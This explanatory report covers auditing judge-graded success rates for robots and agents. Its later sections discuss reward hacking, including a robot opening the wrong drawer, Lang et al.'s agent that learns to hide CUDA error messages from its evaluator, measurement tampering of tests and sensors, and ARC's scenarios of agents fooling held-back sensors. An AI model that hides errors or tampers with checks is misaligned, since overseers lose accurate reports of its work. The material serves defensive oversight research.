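*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that a targeted audit can be less precise than a random one if the model's uncertainty scores are poor. For example, if the judge model gives low uncertainty scores to the plugs that stop just short, few of them will enter the sample, and each one that does will have a large weight. Reserving perhaps half of the audit for random selection limits this problem.

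The size of the audit depends on the claim. Suppose the overseer wants to say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of recorded successes are false. If the true share were 1%, the probability that a random sample of n contained no false successes would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% at n = 299, so the overseer must check about 300 recorded successes and find that all of them are genuine. If the sample contains one false success, it must include at least 473 recorded successes to support the same claim. If it contains two, it must include at least 628.

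The overseer should fix the sample size in advance and audit only once, because almost any robot would eventually pass if the audit were repeated until a sample contained no false successes. The overseer should also calculate how often a good robot would pass. A robot with 0.5% false successes among its recorded successes meets the 1% limit, but a sample of 299 would contain no false successes only 22% of the time. A larger sample that permits a few errors would pass this robot more often under the same 1% limit.

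These numbers hold only if the audit detects every faulty connector. If the electrical test and inspection detect only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.25%, not 1%.

### What to publish with a success rate

A success rate is hard to interpret without the criterion, the errors of the checks and the way the overseer chose the audited attempts. Fiedler recommends publishing a judge's J for each system under comparison, with confidence intervals, so that readers can tell whether a correction is trustworthy. For the connector, the published record could look like this:

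| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Within 2 mm of the end of the socket for three seconds after release, with no damage |
| Attempts | 10,000, including aborted attempts and those without a report |
| Raw rate | Judge model accepted 72% |
| Audit | 300 attempts, chosen at random after the robot had submitted its reports |
| Reference measurement | Electrical test, then opening the housing |
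| Judge's errors in the audit | Accepted 46 of 115 failures and rejected 9 of 185 successes |
| Estimated success rate | 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 64% |
| Method | Prediction-powered inference |
| Conditions | Robot software, judge version, camera position, connector types and dates |

The record should also state how many audited attempts the inspectors couldn't classify. If there were 15 among the 300, leaving them out could bias the rate, since unclear cases may fail more often than clear ones. The overseer can calculate the estimate twice, counting all 15 first as successes and then as failures. The two results would differ by 5 percentage points, about the same as the sampling margin of error.

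## What happens when the agent is trained on the check

An overseer with a good judge model may want to use the model's verdicts to train the robot as well as grade it. Reinforcement learning then reinforces any behavior the judge scores highly, including failures it wrongly passes, so the judge can become less reliable during training even though it stays the same.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good insertions. It accepts only 5% of attempts in which the robot drops the plug, but 90% of those in which the plug stops 3 mm short. The table shows how training might proceed.

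| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plug fully seated | 50% | 70% |
| Plug dropped | 45% | 5% |
| Plug 3 mm short | 5% | 25% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 54% | 89% |
| Share of failures that the judge accepts | 13.5% | 76% |

The robot has improved by 20 points rather than 35. Most of its remaining failures are now the kind that the judge misses. Correcting the 89% with the Rogan–Gladen formula and the error rates from before training makes the estimate worse, raising it to 93%, because the formula assumes that the judge still catches most failures.

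The hand that hovered in front of a ball in 2017 came out of the same process.

### How an evaluator scores what it can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. The evaluator compares pairs of attempts, as the judges did in 2017, and fills in the unseen part with beliefs. For each course of events that fits the observations, the evaluator has a probability. The apparent value of an attempt is the average over those possibilities:

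apparent value = sum of P(events | observations) × true value of those events

If the same events always produce the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons ordinary training favours the behaviour with the highest average apparent value. The evaluator overestimates some attempts and underestimates others, so on average:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent's behaviour with the truly best behaviour. **Deceptive inflation** means that the agent's behaviour appears more valuable than the best behaviour and causes more overestimation. **Overjustification** means that it causes less underestimation than the best behaviour but has a lower true value, because the agent wastes effort on proving that it did well.

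Whenever training selects a worse behaviour because it looks better, either overestimation has risen (deceptive inflation), underestimation has fallen (overjustification), or both. This is because the behaviour's apparent value is higher and its true value is lower, so overestimation minus underestimation must have increased.

Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. A connector robot would show this behavior if it learned in training to keep its gripper between the camera and a gap. The robot would overjustify if it pulled out each seated plug to show the camera the undamaged contacts, then wore them down by pushing the plug back in.

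### A software installation with a hidden error

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, which the evaluator would dislike if it were visible. With a one-point penalty for hiding a failure, the values are:

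| What happened after the drivers were installed | True value | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Two successes |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | One success and an error |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | One success |
| Agent stopped without trying CUDA | 1 | One success |

The last two rows produce the same log. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a log with one success has an apparent value of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for an honest error message.

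If the CUDA installation works half the time, the two ways of attempting it compare like this:

| Behaviour | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 |
| Hide errors | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.0 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. The evaluator overestimates this behaviour by 1.5 points, which makes it deceptive inflation.

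A more suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive to hide errors if it put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. But suspicion can cause the other problem, overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The best behaviour is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but its apparent value is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown has an apparent value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and hiding errors has one of about −2.9. Training then favours an installation that will probably fail, because the error message proves that the agent hid nothing. The true value is 3.5 points lower than if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

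### What knowing the evaluator's beliefs would recover

Ordinary training software treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Software given the evaluator's exact beliefs after each log could instead use the choices to infer the true values, within limits. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the values up to a constant, which doesn't matter, and up to any differences that cancel out in the evaluator's beliefs. They call these remaining differences the ambiguity.

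The CUDA example has this ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, we can infer from the evaluator's choices only that a successful CUDA step is worth 10 points on average. Both cases could be worth 10, or a normal success could be worth 0 and a success with error messages switched off could be worth 20. Collecting more comparisons doesn't settle which values are right, and an agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors.

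In a similar example with the Python library NumPy, the choices unambiguously determine all the values. Slightly wrong assumptions about the evaluator's beliefs then cause only slight errors in the values.

Lang and colleagues also tried this with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour in all four of their test cases. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those three results to luck. In the fourth, the coin-flip installation above, the agent still hid errors.

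Real evaluators are harder to model because their beliefs differ and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. For the connector, adding a sensor that distinguishes the two cases is probably easier than finding out what each reviewer assumes about a hidden gap.

### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) measured what happens when a robot arm trains on a judge model. The arm was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer opened at least 54 mm. If it didn't, but the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure.

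The reward came from Robometer, a judge model that receives eight video frames and the instruction and returns a probability of success. For comparison, other training runs used the simulator's own measurement of whether the task was complete. The researchers trained five agents with each reward and tested each agent on 512 simulated attempts. They then moved three agents per reward to a real arm without further training and gave each 40 trials.

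| | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success at least as much and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 points between the two rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25.

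A developer who tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied with the Robometer runs. The same problem occurred with RoboReward 8B as the judge, where three runs raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points.

### Why the judge's accuracy looked good

Developers often measure a judge by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random success a higher score than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the robot's attempts before training, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

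The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. Wrong-drawer failures were about 17% of all failures. Most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise, and the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.914 for them:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even a judge no better than chance on wrong-drawer failures would have had an overall AUROC of 0.84. In another set of runs, with a different starting control program and drawer layout, Robometer usually scored wrong-drawer failures above successes (AUROC 0.372), but its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

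Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Evidently it detected that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

### How training reweights outcomes

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the robot's initial behaviour. A standard result gives the behaviour that best balances this penalty against the reward:

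new share = old share × exp(score / β) / average of exp(score / β) over all attempts

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is large, the robot changes little, and an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all attempts, even if successful attempts score higher.

Before training, the average Robometer score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Take β = 0.5 and, for simplicity, give every attempt the average score for its outcome:

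| Outcome | Old share | exp(score / 0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.43 | 47% |

These shares are close to the 27% and 25% that Luo and colleagues measured, though a different value of β would fit less well. The share of other failures shrinks, and both successes and wrong-drawer failures replace them. Individual attempts with the other control program changed in the same way. When the researchers repeated the same starting situations after training, 302 attempts that had been "other" failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

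With a small β, only the highest scores matter. If wrong-drawer failures get those scores, they eventually replace successes too. This happened in both runs of a more restricted training method, in which the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. The robot's success rate fell, so a developer would at least have noticed that something was wrong.

The formula is exact for the ideal solution but only approximate for full training. Full training can also produce behaviour the robot never showed before.

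### A test to run before training

Since the formula uses only the initial robot's attempts, an overseer can apply it before any training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the untrained robot, for a few hundred attempts at most.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace.

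On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the average of all attempts. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The robot tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the red cube and should be compared with successful stacks.

The researchers predicted the results for three arrangements of the cubes before training. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one position, so they expected trouble only when a decoy of nearly the same red was in that position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and the success rate rose above 80%.

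The test was right in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. It needed between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in a single training run. But all nine studies come from the team that devised the test and cover only two tasks.

The test also can't find a failure that nobody has listed. For the connector, the overseer would have to think of "3 mm short" as a category and then open the housings to label the plugs. If plugs in that category scored well above the robot's average, training on that judge would probably produce more of them.

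### Re-rendering the images

Luo and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for changing behaviour only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Their fix changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, software copies the simulator's state, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and re-renders the frames. A robot that opened the wrong drawer gets no credit, because that drawer hasn't moved in the new frames.

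On the drawer task, training on these images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks. The problem returned when the researchers redrew the final state without moving anything back, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the improvement. They also tried withholding reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

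The repair needs no labels, but the training must happen in a simulator. It also wouldn't help with a plug that stops 3 mm short, because the instruction names both the plug and the socket, and the software would therefore leave them where they were.

### Comparing perceived with true success

When a judge gives rewards throughout an attempt, the robot has even more chances to find the judge's mistakes. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots that started with random movements, using only a judge model's estimates of progress as the reward. Their own judge, SOLE-R1, describes what has changed since the last frames before it estimates progress. They tested it on 40 tasks, most of them simulated.

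With SOLE-R1 as the judge, the robot reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 it did so on 7. For each task, the researchers compared *perceived success*, the highest progress that the judge reported, with *true success*, the highest reward that the robot earned on the task's real measure. The comparison separates two reasons for failing to learn:

| Perceived success | True success | Interpretation |
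|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The robot has learned to exploit the judge's errors |
| Low | Low | The judge recognises failure but gives the robot too little guidance |

The high–low pattern is **reward hacking**, which means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It accounted for most of the failures with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models, while SOLE-R1's failures were more often low–low. A manual review found that in 42% of the GPT-5 cases, the judge's main error was describing a success that the images contradicted, compared with 9% of the SOLE-R1 cases. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as the moment of contact.

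Low–low failures are the safer kind for an overseer because the robot doesn't appear to have learned the task. Robots exploited the judge, SOLE-R1, much more when the researchers removed recordings of real failed attempts from its training data and kept only near-perfect ones, some of them partly reversed. Without the real failures, SOLE-R1 had seen too few attempts that looked almost right.

Comparing perceived success with true success can miss a kind of failure that is becoming more common. In the drawer experiment, both rates rose together and neither was low, but wrong-drawer failures also increased. An overseer who plots the two rates should therefore also count each kind of failure.

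### When several sensors agree falsely

A robot rewarded on the basis of one camera only has to make the task look done in that camera's view. If the reward also requires a force sensor and an electrical test to show that a plug is seated, the robot earns nothing for a plug that only looks seated. But an agent with enough control over its surroundings might make every measurement indicate success without achieving the outcome, which is called **measurement tampering**. For example, a coding agent tampers if it rewrites the tests that its program is supposed to pass.

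*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides an early set of tests for methods that detect measurement tampering. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements. The measurements are always right in the "trusted" examples, but in the "untrusted" ones they may all be yes when the true answer is no. A detection method is allowed to use the texts and the measurements, but not the true answers for the untrusted examples.

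| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | How they can agree falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a list after a short program runs | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The program leaves a hard rock and overwrites the other two readings |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its target profit | An auditor's three checks of the bank account | The AI forges a bank website and transaction records |
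| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten version should then have | Other conditions add similar features |
| Function correctness | A computer function works | Between 5 and 10 test cases | The function passes every test but is wrong |

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. To predict them accurately, the model might have to compute internally whether the diamond is gone. They then trained a **probe**, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to extract this information.

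The most successful probe relied on tampering that faked only some of the measurements. If the hardness reading is "yes" and the other two are "no", something has probably interfered. The probe learned to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, in the hope that it would also detect tampering that faked all the measurements. Another probe learned to distinguish trusted examples whose measurements were all "yes" from untrusted ones, on the assumption that faked examples would look stranger than genuine ones.

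On the first three datasets, both probes beat simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted examples. On the stories and the text properties, the probes still scored well below a model trained on the true answers. On function correctness, the baselines beat all the new methods. This may be because a wrong function that fails a few tests doesn't leave the same traces as a failed attempt at forgery.

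These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current models have, and the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples instead of training an agent that discovered it. *CRITICHACK* did train agents, but those agents had to fool only one judge. Neither study measures how readily a robot would learn to fool several different sensors at once.

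The Alignment Research Center (ARC) approaches the same problem from theory. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers a model that is excellent at predicting what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The aim is to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which somebody tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. The idea is to look for predictions produced by an unusual mechanism inside the model. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it has worked out but its overseer can't see.

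### Holding back a sensor

One defence is to keep some sensors out of training and look at them only afterwards. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this idea and several related ones could fail, but does not claim that these failures are likely.

In the version that ARC considers, people use the held-back sensors to give better answers about what happened, and a model learns to reproduce those answers. ARC objects that the model could learn to predict the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden ones, and then give the answer a person would infer from them, which would be right only when the sensors are accurate. An AI system might also find the hidden sensors, or guess their positions from the overseer's past habits.

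The overseer can keep some readings out of training and use them only to compare with the others. Suppose the robot's reward depends on one camera, and the overseer holds back an electrical test. The robot can gain reward by faking a good image, but it gains nothing more by also faking a good electrical reading. If faking the electrical reading takes any effort, training will tend to remove that behavior.

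Holding a sensor back from training leaves three difficulties. First, one action may happen to fool both the training sensor and the held-back one. For example, a screen in front of the training camera would also block a held-back camera beside it, so the held-back sensor should be of a different kind. Second, someone other than the agent, such as a thief, may want to fool every sensor. Third, the held-back sensor becomes less useful each time the overseer acts on its alarms.

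A calculation shows why. Suppose a training method is equally likely to be good or bad, and produces robots in these proportions:

| | Does the task | Fools only the training camera | Fools both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good method | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Bad method | 20% | 60% | 20% |

If the first robot passes the held-back test, the probability that it really does the task is 81%. If three robots in a row fail and the fourth passes, the probability for the fourth is only 52%, because the failures are evidence that the method is bad. If the overseer also adjusted the training to avoid the alarm, this would favour robots that fool both sensors, and the probability would probably fall further. After an alarm, it is therefore better to find out what went wrong and change the method than to keep training robots until one passes.

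ARC also considers predicting what hypothetical sensors would show. A model could learn to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and the overseer could then get predictions for hundreds of sensors that nobody has installed. But all the training examples come from sensors that exist. If the model can distinguish these from hypothetical sensors, its predictions for the hypothetical ones may be meaningless. And if the agent would have found and disabled such a sensor, the correct prediction is the false reading that the disabled sensor would have given.

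Another proposal is to run an experiment afterwards, perhaps one designed by a second AI system. ARC points out that the experiment's instruments may be compromised too, or that the experiment may itself create the evidence of tampering. The overseer could trust only short experiments, because exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than faking evidence of it from scratch. In ARC's counterexample, the agent can tamper for 10N + 100 steps to make the tampering take N steps to expose. Simple tampering takes 200 steps and can be exposed in 10. After 3,100 steps of tampering, exposure takes 300, which is longer than faking the evidence would take, so the most thoroughly compromised state looks the safest.

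Some of ARC's scenarios involve abilities far beyond those of a connector robot, such as using an army of tiny machines to replace objects with convincing fakes. They show that no arrangement of sensors is safe against every possible agent. A robot arm that learns from camera images and never receives the results of an electrical test is much easier to guard against.

### Keeping a check useful during training

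At least one check should stay out of training. Luo and colleagues also recommend monitoring training with measurements that don't depend on the reward. For the connector, the judge could score the camera video, and the overseer should keep the results from the electrical test and the opened housings out of the reward, the judge's training data and the robot's logs.

Results from the held-back check can also influence the agent through developers' choices. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of the robot, tests each on 50 insertions with the held-back check, and keeps the best. If all ten truly succeed 70% of the time, the best will score about 80% on average, by luck alone. The developer needs a fresh set of insertions to measure the chosen version's success rate. The overseer can also use one held-back check to choose between versions and another for the final verdict, so that the final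 check hasn't influenced the choice.

The overseer should also open connectors from the attempts with the highest scores, because training will produce more attempts like them. If 8 of the 40 highest-scoring insertions are failures and 7 of those stopped short, stopping short is the failure to fix before the next round. The overall success rate still has to come from a random sample.

After each round, the overseer should measure the judge's error rates again on attempts by the newly trained robot, because the old rates can quickly become useless. For the robot in the table at the start of this section, about a quarter of the attempts that the judge accepted after training were failures, compared with about an eighth before.

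The developer can add newly discovered failures to the judge's training data, and SOLE-R1's results suggest that real failures are especially valuable there. The robot may still find a different weakness in the judge during its next round of training. If the success rate measured by the judge keeps rising while the audited rate stays flat or falls, the developer should stop training and return to the last version that passed the audit.
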